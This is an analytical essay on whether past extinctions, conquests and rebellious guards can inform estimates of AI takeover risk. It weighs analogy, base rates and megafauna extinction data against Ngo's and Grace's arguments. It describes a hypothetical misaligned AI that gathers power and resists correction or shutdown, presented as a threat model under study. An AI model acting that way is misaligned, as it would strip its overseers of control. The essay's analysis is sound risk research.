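# What past extinctions, conquests and the growth of governments can tell us about AI risk

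## How a past case can bear on the risk from AI

Historical arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) compare the arrival of very capable machines with earlier events in which one party came to dominate another. The usual examples are the species that humans drove extinct, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the trading companies that ended up ruling territory, and modern states, which grew far stronger than any person under them. Writers who fear advanced AI treat these cases as warnings. Sceptics cite other cases or deny that these ones apply to AI.

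Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is therefore impossible to count how often one escapes human control, as an insurer can count house fires. Anyone estimating the risk must reason either from theory about what goals such a system would have and what it could do, or from comparison with something that has already happened. Forecasters who put a number on the danger use both.

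### The basic argument for takeover

The usual argument for fearing AI is that companies and governments will build systems that outdo people at planning, persuasion, science and engineering, because such systems are useful. Some will be goal-directed, meaning that they choose their actions over long periods to bring about some outcome. Developers shape a system's goals only indirectly, through training, so on this argument at least some systems will be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers or users did not intend. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and when nobody can switch the system off, so a misaligned system would have reason to gather power and resist correction. If it were also much more capable than the people opposing it, it would outcompete them. The result would be a takeover, a lasting loss of human control through either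 sudden seizure or slow displacement. A takeover could lead to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible loss of most of humanity's prospects.

Conquests and extinctions are mostly evidence about the last of these steps, where a much more capable party is already pursuing goals that conflict with a weaker party's. They provide little evidence about whether training will produce misaligned systems in the first place. The conquistadors' desire for gold didn't come from an engineering failure, whereas an AI system's goals come from a process that its developers partly control.

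Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a misaligned superintelligence will one day try to take control, and a 50% chance that such an attempt would succeed. Their estimate of the risk of takeover by that route is 15%. If the historical record persuades them that the more capable side succeeds 80% of the time, their estimate rises to 24%. More examples of conquest could not raise it above 30%, because the remaining doubt is about whether a superintelligence will make the attempt.

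### Possibility, base rates and mechanisms

People may cite a past case to show that something can happen, to estimate how often it happens, or to explain what causes it. These uses need different evidence, and switching between them leads to much confusion.

One case is enough to show that something can happen. The Praetorian Guard, the household troops of the Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and then auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus. So soldiers can turn on a ruler even when he pays, equips and houses them himself, but we can't tell from this case whether one guard in three does this or one in three hundred.

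A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, the set of past cases among which the new case is counted. Forecasting from base rates is called the outside view, while the inside view starts from a model of how the particular case works. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that illustrates the difference. Kahneman and a small team of academics were designing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member guessed how long the team would need to prepare its proposal. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the one member with long experience of such work how similar teams had fared. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's project took eight years.

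The curriculum team knew what kind of project it was working on, but people don't agree on which class a superintelligence belongs to. The record looks reassuring if it is classed as a new technology, since no technology has ended humanity, though any living observer would find that record whatever the odds had been. The record looks much worse if a superintelligence is classed as the arrival of an abler competitor. When people cannot agree on the class, the base rate depends mostly on which one they choose, so it deserves little more trust than a plain analogy.

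Explaining why an outcome happens requires fewer cases but more knowledge of each. If a historian can establish why the Praetorian Guard was able to sell the Roman throne, a reader can ask whether the same conditions would hold for an AI system, without needing to know how many other guards there were. Most historical arguments about AI depend on this use of past cases, and it is the use most often left implicit.

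### When an analogy is sound

A historical analogy, as the term is used here, is an inference that a new case will turn out like a past one because the two share the features that produced the past outcome. A disanalogy is a difference between the cases that bears on whether the new one will have the same outcome. The emphasis on what produced the outcome comes from philosophers of science, who have put much effort into distinguishing sound analogies from loose ones.

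The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count the properties that the two cases share, but this doesn't work. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that if two things agree in nine known properties out of ten, there is a 0.9 probability that they will agree in a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that nobody has a principled way to count properties, and that the list will depend on who draws it up, since advocates of an analogy emphasize similarities and critics emphasize differences. Counting can also favor the weaker analogy. For example, biologists have found microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the Mars of today, which is also bitterly cold, than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the warmer Mars is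 the better candidate for life even though it resembles Antarctica less.

In 1966 the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for arguing by analogy from a known case to a new one. The two cases must share observable features. In the known case, those features must be causally connected to the outcome that is being inferred for the new one. The new case must also not be known to lack any essential property of the known case. Physicists once worked out how heat is conducted by analogy with fluid flow, and in Hesse's view they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

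Hesse's causal condition seems slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, loosened the conditions in 2010 and reduced them to two tests. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case. Causation is the most common connection, but a strong correlation or a mathematical proof is also enough. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

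The Praetorians show how the tests work. The Guard could sell the throne because it was armed, controlled the approaches to the palace, and faced no other force in Rome that could stop it; superior intelligence played no part. A comparison based on guards and AI systems both being "powerful servants" therefore fails Bartha's first test, since many powerful servants are never in a position to seize a throne. A comparison with an AI system that runs an organisation's security, where nobody else can step in, passes it. The second test is harder. Guardsmen wanted money and status, as people generally do, but what an AI system wants is disputed. Developers can also try out a system thousands of times before relying on it, which no emperor could do with his guard. However, an operator may run a million copies of one system, so that a single fault appears in all of them at once.

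Bartha (2020) concedes the philosopher John Norton's point that analogy has no universal logic and that whether each inference holds depends on facts specific to the case. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people therefore tend to use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better; the study of superintelligence fits that description.

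### How far one case should move an estimate

Even a sound analogy may be weak evidence. The standard measure of strength is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence E and hypothesis H,

LR = P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H).

The odds on H after learning E equal the odds before learning E multiplied by this ratio. This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

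Suppose a reader gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim (H) that a large gap in ability usually ends with the more capable side in lasting control. She then reads a gripping account of how a few hundred soldiers brought down an empire. If H is true, the chance that history would contain at least one such story is perhaps 99%. But people have fought thousands of wars, and freak results turn up in any collection of that size, so the chance might be 90% even if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, which raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.275 and her probability from 20% to 21.6%.

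Suppose someone compiles a full list of encounters between unequal parties, regardless of how they ended, and draws one at random. In that encounter, the abler side won lasting control. If the probability of that result was 80% on H and 40% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who gave H a probability of 20% should raise it to 33%. Three independent draws with the same result would raise it from 20% to 67%. These encounters are stronger evidence than the gripping story because nobody picked them for their endings. Two conquests a few years apart, with the second commander copying the first, provide less evidence than two independent cases.

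The figures here are invented, but the effect is general. A further complication is that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content of an analogical argument is usually part of one's background knowledge already, and updating on what one already knows changes nothing. A person who has known about the Spanish conquests since school, for example, learns nothing new when an essay reminds her of them. One solution, suggested by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is to use analogies earlier, to show that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. This may be the best account of what the famous cases have contributed to the debate on AI. They give people a reason not to start from a negligible number, but they are much less useful for choosing between 5% and 50%.

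### What a list of precedents can prove

Worried writers have tried to get round the weakness of single cases by piling up many. The most ambitious lists go through the ways in which a superintelligence might go wrong and find historical partners for each. A full one can run to thirteen dangers:

1. takeover by a more capable party;
2. the pull towards power that very different goals have in common;
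3. hired force that turns on its employer;
4. targets that get gamed;
5. processes too fast for human oversight;
6. the rewriting of people's values;
7. races in which caution loses;
8. systems that turn suffering into profit;
9. costs that fall on bystanders;
10. leaders who knowingly gamble on disaster;
11. selection for deceit;
12. dependence so deep that nobody dares to pull the plug;
13. drift away from a founding purpose.

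Precedents are easy to find. Chinese suppliers added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to milk because buyers tested for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, and infants died as a result. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes while its staff watched.

Such a list shows that each of these dangers has already occurred in some form without any superintelligence, so they cannot be dismissed as science fiction. Because the cases come from biology, finance, war and religion, it is also hard to attribute them all to the peculiarities of one period. Each entry provides a mechanism that a reader can test in the way Hesse and Bartha recommend.

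The list cannot be used to estimate a rate, because it includes only cases that fit. It leaves out the guards who served out their time and the milk that was harmless. In the terms of the worked example, each new entry has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so lengthening the list does not help. The entries are also weaker evidence about takeover than their number suggests, because many of them end in recovery. The Janissaries, the slave infantry of the Ottoman sultans, killed the reforming sultan Osman II in 1622 and obstructed his successors for two centuries, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Carthage nearly fell to its own unpaid mercenaries, and then beat them. If takeover means a lasting loss of control, these are near misses. A worried reader could reasonably reply that two centuries is a long time and that the Janissaries were no cleverer than the sultans. But that reply rests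 on a theory about what superior intelligence would add, and the list provides no evidence about that.

### An experiment in forecasting by analogy

Researchers can test whether analogies improve forecasts, at least for ordinary events. Green and Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, initially suspected that people find one analogy that suits them and then stop looking. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to prove that it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled some 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

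The two researchers wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that participants might recognise. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Some experts simply made a forecast. Others first had to list as many similar cases as they could, note similarities and differences, score each case for similarity from 0 to 10, and say which possible outcome each case matched. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-scoring case as the forecast, so that it did not depend on the expert's hunch.

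| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a method (106 forecasts) | 32% |
| Structured analogies (97 forecasts) | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest (23 forecasts) | 60% |

The structured method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, most strikingly in the dispute over the dam, where accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. Neither long experience as a conflict specialist nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved the forecasts. In 22 cases, the experts' forecasts contradicted the analogies they had just listed. The experts were right in 25% of these cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%. Green and Armstrong (2007) later published the same main figures in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

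The percentages rest on limited evidence. The study covered only eight conflicts, the 60% comes from 23 forecasts, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could think of no analogy went into the group without a method, although they were slightly more accurate than the rest of that group.

It is even harder to apply these results to superintelligence. The experts were comparing human disputes with other human disputes and choosing from a short list of outcomes that included the true one, and the best results came from people who had lived through their closest case. Nobody has lived through the arrival of a superintelligence, and nobody can yet check forecasts about it. The procedure seems more applicable to AI than the accuracy figures are. It would be sensible for people on either side of the AI debate to list several cases before making a forecast,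 write down the differences, and take the outcomes into account even when they are unwelcome. Most uses of history in the debate omit all three steps.

### The complaint that AI analogies are not arguments

Some critics go further and want people to stop relying on analogies for AI altogether. They argue that comparing AI to aliens, chimpanzees or a sorcerer's apprentice makes the audience feel that it has a model of how AI systems will behave, when the comparison isn't based on any credible model. They also argue that the comparisons are selective. People who expect trouble liken training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and dangerous when grown, but one could equally liken it to raising a golden retriever. The critics do accept analogies that explain a concept. They also accept cases in a reference class, provided that someone has searched for all the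 relevant cases and not only the frightening ones.

Independent evidence supports the worry that metaphors affect judgement. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity, and traces how such framings influence policy. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still chose policing.

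The strongest reply from defenders of analogy is that sceptics usually rely on analogies too. A sceptic who expects AI systems to grow up inside human society, learn from its culture and be good company is implicitly comparing them to children, and a hidden comparison is harder to challenge than an open one. Defenders also say that one should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make. AI systems are like domestic animals in some respects and wholly unlike them in others, so it is pointless to ask whether the two are alike overall. Others accept that analogies rank below reference classes, and reference classes below worked-out models, but think that people arrive at models by exchanging and criticising analogies.

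A dispute in copyright law suggests that an analogy can be useful when it leads to a question of fact. Artists suing the makers of image generators called these systems sophisticated collage tools that keep compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Others replied that a better comparison was an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The two comparisons differ on whether the systems store copies, which is a factual question, and once it has been identified the comparisons are no longer needed. The critics are right about analogies that never lead to such a question, but they have not shown that all analogies fail in this way.

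### Five questions for every case

Mostly the same questions are worth asking about each historical case. They follow from the basic argument and the tests above, and they apply equally to alarming and reassuring cases.

1. How large was the gap in ability, and in what did it consist? "More intelligent" may turn out to mean better weapons, better organisation, immunity to a disease or simply greater numbers, and a superintelligence might have some of these advantages and lack others.
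2. Did the stronger side need the weaker? A conqueror who needs labourers or taxpayers has a reason to keep them alive and sometimes to bargain with them. One who needs only the land does not.
3. What did the two sides compete for? Conflict over a resource that both must have differs from conflict over something that one side hardly uses, and much harm in history came as a by-product, with no contest at all.
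4. Could the weaker side respond in time? It had to notice the danger, understand it and act together before the balance had shifted too far. A slow process leaves more room for this, though it may also be harder to notice.
5. What happened in similar cases that people seldom cite? For each famous victory there may be expeditions that failed, species that survived or companies that went bankrupt, and without them nobody can tell a regularity from a memorable exception.

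## Animal species driven extinct by humans

People who argue from history that a superintelligence could overpower humanity often start with what humans did to other animals. The gap in ability is the widest in history, and biologists have counted the losses with some care. All five questions apply, because humans competed with some species, ate others, bred a few, and destroyed many more without noticing them.

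### The second species argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep control of their own affairs once they share the world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest gorillas have to live in. Russell told the NZ Herald that their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a similar remark that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2015. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

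The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its name. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from the observation that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that this is how they control the world more than any other species does. AI systems will eventually be better at the same tasks. If those systems don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

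1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned and will compete with human ones.
4. Those systems will gain control of humanity's future.

The last premise is the one that the history of other species can test. It rests on a generalisation that AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) spells out: humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better, so anything that surpasses humans in those respects would come to dominate them in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He likes the argument but calls it far from airtight.

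One early objection was that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who had made this objection, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell noted that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet better memory has not helped chimpanzees against humans. Russell's reply shows that one side can dominate without being better at everything, but it leaves open which abilities matter.

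### The loss of the large land animals

Until about 50,000 years ago, every continent except Antarctica had many kinds of very large animals, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, giant relatives of the wombat. Palaeontologists call animals above a certain weight, usually about 45 kg, megafauna. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) reviewed their disappearance in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, 46 (81%) died out. The 11 survivors are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two large bovines. In total, 134 species of land mammals weighing 100 kg or more disappeared, compared with very few weighing between 1 and 9 kg.

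This bias towards size is unusual. *After the mammoths*, a review of the ecological aftermath, contrasts it with Earth's other great extinctions, in which it is hard to say what made a species vulnerable.

The losses also happened at different times in different places. The table's percentages for northern Eurasia and North America come from *Large-scale mitogenomic analysis of the phylogeography of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* and refer to genera (groups of related species) of mammals heavier than 45 kg. The other entries follow Svenning and colleagues.

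| Region | When most losses occurred | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Spread over a very long period | Moderate; an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog among the later losses |
| Northern Eurasia | At various times from 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | About 36% of large genera by 11,000 years ago |
| North America | From 20,000–15,000 years ago | About 72% of large genera by 11,000 years ago |
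| South America | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, some as late as 7,000–5,000 | All elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses |
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 years ago | In Australia, every land species of 50 kg or more |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Elephant birds and other large animals |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Moas, the giant flightless birds |

Wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, the well-dated extinctions happened around the time it arrived or later. Giant animals survived longest in New Zealand, which people reached last.

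### Humans or climate

The ice ages brought sharp swings in climate, and researchers have argued for two centuries about whether these killed the large animals. Svenning and colleagues think the evidence against climate as the cause is strong. Many earlier glacial cycles were as severe as the last one, and some were worse, yet none selectively wiped out the largest animals. Elephant relatives survived every change of climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, then vanished from both. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, and many had varied diets and tolerated a wide range of conditions.

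Some of the best evidence comes from fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters and leave spores in lake mud. By counting the spores in each layer, researchers can estimate when the herds thinned out. In northern Australia the count drops about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In eastern North America it drops before the Younger Dryas, a sharp cold spell that some researchers had blamed for the decline. Mastodon tusks, which record an animal's growth, show that mastodons were maturing at younger ages during their last thousand years, which is not what one would expect of starving animals.

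Other specialists remain unconvinced. A team of archaeologists and other scientists classified 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 for *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025). Of these papers, 23% attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23% mainly to climate and 20% to both, while a third gave no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by 36% to 17%, while those in journals devoted to the Quaternary, the geological period in question, favoured climate by 31% to 15%. Svenning and his co-authors are mostly ecologists, so their confidence may owe something to their field. In *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* (2021), Murchie and colleagues think it likely that no single factor explains the losses worldwide and that each ecosystem faced its own mixture of pressures.

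Counting papers doesn't settle the matter, however. The same survey found that global studies overwhelmingly favour humans as the cause, as do nearly all island studies, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate. Because the climate was always changing, a study of one region over a few thousand years will nearly always find some change that coincides with a decline. Only a comparison of many regions can show that the declines followed the arrival of people rather than changes in climate. The case for humans as the main cause therefore seems strong overall and weakest in the far north. For the argument about AI, the remaining doubt affects how many extinctions to attribute to humans more than whether humans caused many of them. A reader who blamed humans for only half of the 46 lost giants would still conclude that humans wiped out 40% of the class.

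### By-products of human activity

Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can drive them extinct. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 7%, it shrinks by about 2% a year, too little for any hunter to notice. It halves every 35 years, and after 350 years fewer than ten animals are left. The same rate of killing would hardly affect a species that can grow by 50% a year. These figures are invented, but models of hunting that use realistic breeding rates also predict that the largest species will go extinct first. Many early hunters also ate plants, fish and small game, so they could survive and keep hunting big animals even after these became rare.

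Humans often drove species extinct slowly. Paul Martin, the American scientist who revived the overhunting theory in the 1960s, imagined hunters sweeping rapidly through North America. But archaeologists have found sites in South America where people killed large animals over some 10,000 years, and Svenning and colleagues reject rapid overhunting as a general explanation. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an online essay posted under the name kpurens, takes the suddenness of the extinctions as a warning about AI. Sudden collapse did occur in some places, but on the scale of continents the evidence points to decline over many generations.

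Humans also harmed species without hunting them. When the largest plant-eaters disappeared, some scavenging birds, some dung beetles and a large vampire bat died out too. People brought the dingo to Australia, and the thylacine (a striped marsupial predator) and the Tasmanian devil then vanished from the mainland. Sailors and settlers carried rats, pigs and goats to islands whose birds had never met a ground predator.

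In almost all of these cases, nobody wanted the species gone. Mammoth hunters wanted meat, and the sailors had no plans for the birds. People have sometimes exterminated a species deliberately, as when the government of Tasmania paid a bounty for each dead thylacine, but rats and mosquitoes have survived centuries of human efforts to kill them. The worried reading of this history is that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, if it wanted something else and was powerful enough to get it.

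That reading is sound as far as it goes, but not all the mechanisms apply to AI. The largest animals died out mainly because people hunted them for food, which AI systems don't need. An analogy based on hunting therefore fails Bartha's tests, because the feature that produced the outcome is missing from the new case. An analogy based on habitat is stronger, because AI systems and people both need land, electricity, water and metals. A system that expanded without regard for human needs could take these from people, as a farmer who clears a forest takes habitat from the animals living there. Humans are also vulnerable in the way the extinct giants were, because they too are megafauna, weighing more than 45 kg as adults and breeding slowly.

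### Why Africa lost fewer species

Africa, where humans evolved, still has elephants, rhinoceroses, hippopotamuses and giraffes. The usual explanation, which Martin proposed, is that these animals co-evolved with humans. They lived beside early humans for a very long time and could adapt as human hunting slowly improved, whereas animals in Australia and the Americas first met humans who were already expert hunters. Nobody is sure how African animals adapted, but they may have changed in similar ways to animals that people hunt today, which tend to become smaller and reproduce more.

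There are at least two rival explanations for why Africa looks lightly affected. Africa may have lost its vulnerable species earlier, before the period in which extinctions are counted. The largest tortoises, which are easy to catch, disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from islands. Sabre-toothed cats were gone from sub-Saharan Africa more than half a million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Alternatively, parasites and diseases that had evolved alongside humans may have kept human numbers down in Africa.

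The online essay draws hope from Africa, suggesting that as people live with AI systems and adjust to them, they too may become harder to displace. How much hope is justified depends on why Africa's animals survived. If they adapted, they did so over hundreds of thousands of years and through many deaths, whereas AI systems improve from one year to the next. But people can learn from a warning and change their laws within a decade, so the comparison probably understates how fast they can respond. If Africa had already lost its weakest species, the survival of the rest offers no comfort. If disease protected the animals, the lesson is that a weaker party is safer when something outside its control limits the stronger one. A shortage of chips or electricity might limit AI in this way for a while.

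### Extinctions since 1500

Records are much better for the past five centuries. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used the Red List, a worldwide record of species' status kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Of the 163,022 species assessed, 989 were listed as extinct. Only 102 genera have gone extinct since 1500, or 0.45% of those assessed, and 76% of them were confined to islands. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* (Matthews, 2026) reports that island species make up about 75% of the species extinctions the IUCN has documented. According to the Catalan research institute CREAF (2026), Hawaii has lost 70% of its land birds, and Rodrigues, an island in the Indian Ocean, has lost all its native reptiles.

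The biologists Saban and Wiens also studied 912 extinctions of individual species. They found that extinction rates for plants, arthropods (insects and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since fallen, partly because of conservation (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). They also found that past extinctions are a poor guide to which groups are at risk now. Most of the lost species lived on islands and were wiped out by introduced animals, while most of the species now under threat live on the mainland and are losing their habitat.

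This result is a reason to doubt that extinction rates can be applied to AI. Humans were the stronger party in both periods, with the same needs and the same kind of mind, yet the pattern in one period did not predict the pattern in the next. A superintelligence would differ from humans far more than the humans of 2025 differ from those of 1825. The fall in extinction rates also supports a more hopeful view, because it happened while human power was growing. The difference was that some people began to care whether other species survived and had the means to act on it. This makes the argument for AI risk depend more on its premise about the AI's goals.

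### How the base rate depends on the reference class

Forecasters who use animal extinctions as a starting point for estimating AI risk have to decide which species to count. The available figures differ widely depending on that choice.

| Reference class | Period | Lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | About the last 50,000 years | 46 of 57 species | 81% |
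| Land animals of 44 kg or more | 130,000 to 11,700 years ago | 101 of 150 genera | 67% |
| All mammals | Since 1500 | About 89 of 6,234 species | 1.4% |
| All species that the IUCN has assessed | Since 1500 | 989 of 163,022 species | 0.6% |

Murchie and colleagues give the genus count. The figure of 89 mammals comes from Wiens and Saban, who found that mammals make up 9% of the 989 extinct species.

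The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 130. Comparing 50,000 years with 500 explains part of the difference, but not most of it. Adding the 134 large mammals from the earlier losses to the 89 recent ones gives 223 species out of roughly 6,370, or 3.5%. (A few species may appear in both counts, and the sum leaves out smaller mammals that died out before 1500.) Over the whole period, humans may have eliminated four-fifths of the giants but only a few per cent of all mammal species. In *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, Lister (2011) contrasts the event that ended the dinosaurs, which killed about 75% of all species on land and at sea, with the loss of the megafauna, which was confined to large mammals.

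Humans fit neither end of the table well. Like the giants, they are large and slow to breed. But they number more than eight billion and live on every continent, unlike the birds of Hawaii and most other species that went extinct recently, which had tiny ranges. A wide range was not complete protection, since many of the lost giants had lived across whole continents.

Whichever class we choose, the 46 extinctions of giant animals are not independent draws, in the terms of the earlier worked example. They all trace back to the spread of one unusually capable species, so they give us only one case of what happens when such a species appears. The 81% therefore describes how destructive humans were to big animals, not the chance that a new dominant party would be equally destructive.

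### Survival without control

Many large animal species that escaped extinction still declined. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman and colleagues (2023) used modern genomes to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 living species. This is possible because a population's size affects the genetic variety of its descendants. They found declines in 91% of the species, with the steepest among the largest animals, and the timing fitted the spread of humans better than changes in climate. They estimate that the total mass of the world's megafauna fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. Livestock now outweigh all wild land mammals by roughly thirty to one, and humans outweigh those mammals many times over.

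Even when large wild animals recover, it is now usually because humans have decided to leave room for them. Since the 1960s the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800%, and beavers and European bison have increased even faster. Svenning and colleagues attribute this to greater tolerance among people. Where deer or kangaroos have become numerous, people have called for culls.

The second species argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about control than as a claim about extinction. Humans have eliminated only a small share of species, but when people and other large animals want the same land, people nearly always get it. A takeover could leave every human alive and still be an existential catastrophe, so showing that a superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone addresses only part of the worry.

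One can object that wild animals had little control to lose. Before humans arrived, a mammoth's prospects depended on grass, ice and predators, and mammoths made no long-term plans. People have plans and institutions, which give them more to lose but also more ways to defend themselves.

### Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the claim that humans prevailed over other animals through intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Very little of Bob's advantage comes from his own brain; it comes from knowledge that earlier people discovered and passed on, and from the banks, markets and networks through which millions of people cooperate.

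If Grace is right, an AI system that only matched a human in intelligence would on its own be worth about as much as one more person. A system twice as clever as any person could buy somewhat more of the technology that everyone shares, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. How much AI systems gain from society would also depend on what people allow them. If owners sell the systems' work and keep the money, the systems themselves may accumulate little power.

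The fossil record fits Grace's account of human success. Earlier kinds of humans hunted very large animals skillfully, but Svenning and colleagues note that severe, widespread losses came only with modern humans. They suggest growing populations and improving culture as the reason. Over the past 50,000 years, human power has increased enormously while human brains have stayed about the same size, so individual brainpower was at most a precondition for human dominance.

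But the objection changes the second species argument more than it refutes it. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with one another, which would leave them at least as well placed to compete. Ngo had already included this in his version of the argument. He expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AI systems to matter as AI moves from human-level to superhuman ability. The worry is then that a population of machines that share what they learn would compete with a whole human society. Such a population would probably take longer to gain power than a lone genius in a film, and people would have more chances to see it coming.

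### Elephants and gnats

Grace also doubts that cleverer parties generally rule less clever ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, yet they do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. People with an IQ of 130 have only about $6,000 to $18,500 more income a year than people with an average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Wealth, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may lack them. Grace makes a similar point about corporations, which outperform any individual at many tasks but have not ended human control.

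The natural reply is that elephants and gnats hardly compete, because they want different things from the same landscape, and that elephants can't invent insecticide. Humans can, and they still haven't got rid of gnats, although they could drain a marsh where gnats live if they wanted the land. Calculators are better than any human at sums, but they don't dominate anyone. So dominance seems to require a conflict of interests and some means of acting on a plan, as well as intelligence.

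A second common reply is that people are too alike in ability for us to learn much from the differences between them, just as we can learn little about the advantages of being a giant from a small difference in height. Grace anticipates this and points to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach world-champion level until 1997. Chess is evidence that the human range can be wide in a particular skill, but we can't infer from it how wide the range is in the mix of planning, invention and cooperation that gave humans their position, and no two people differ in that mix as much as a human differs from a gorilla.

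Grace's examples show that greater intelligence does not always bring dominance. Of the millions of species alive today, only humans have used intelligence to gain control of the planet. The second species argument therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that something in the human combination of abilities was decisive, and that AI systems could have more of it.

### Whether AI could cause extinction in the same ways

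In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues dispute the comparison on biological grounds. They write that one species causes the extinction of another in one of three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They deny that intelligence is the key factor. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause an extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

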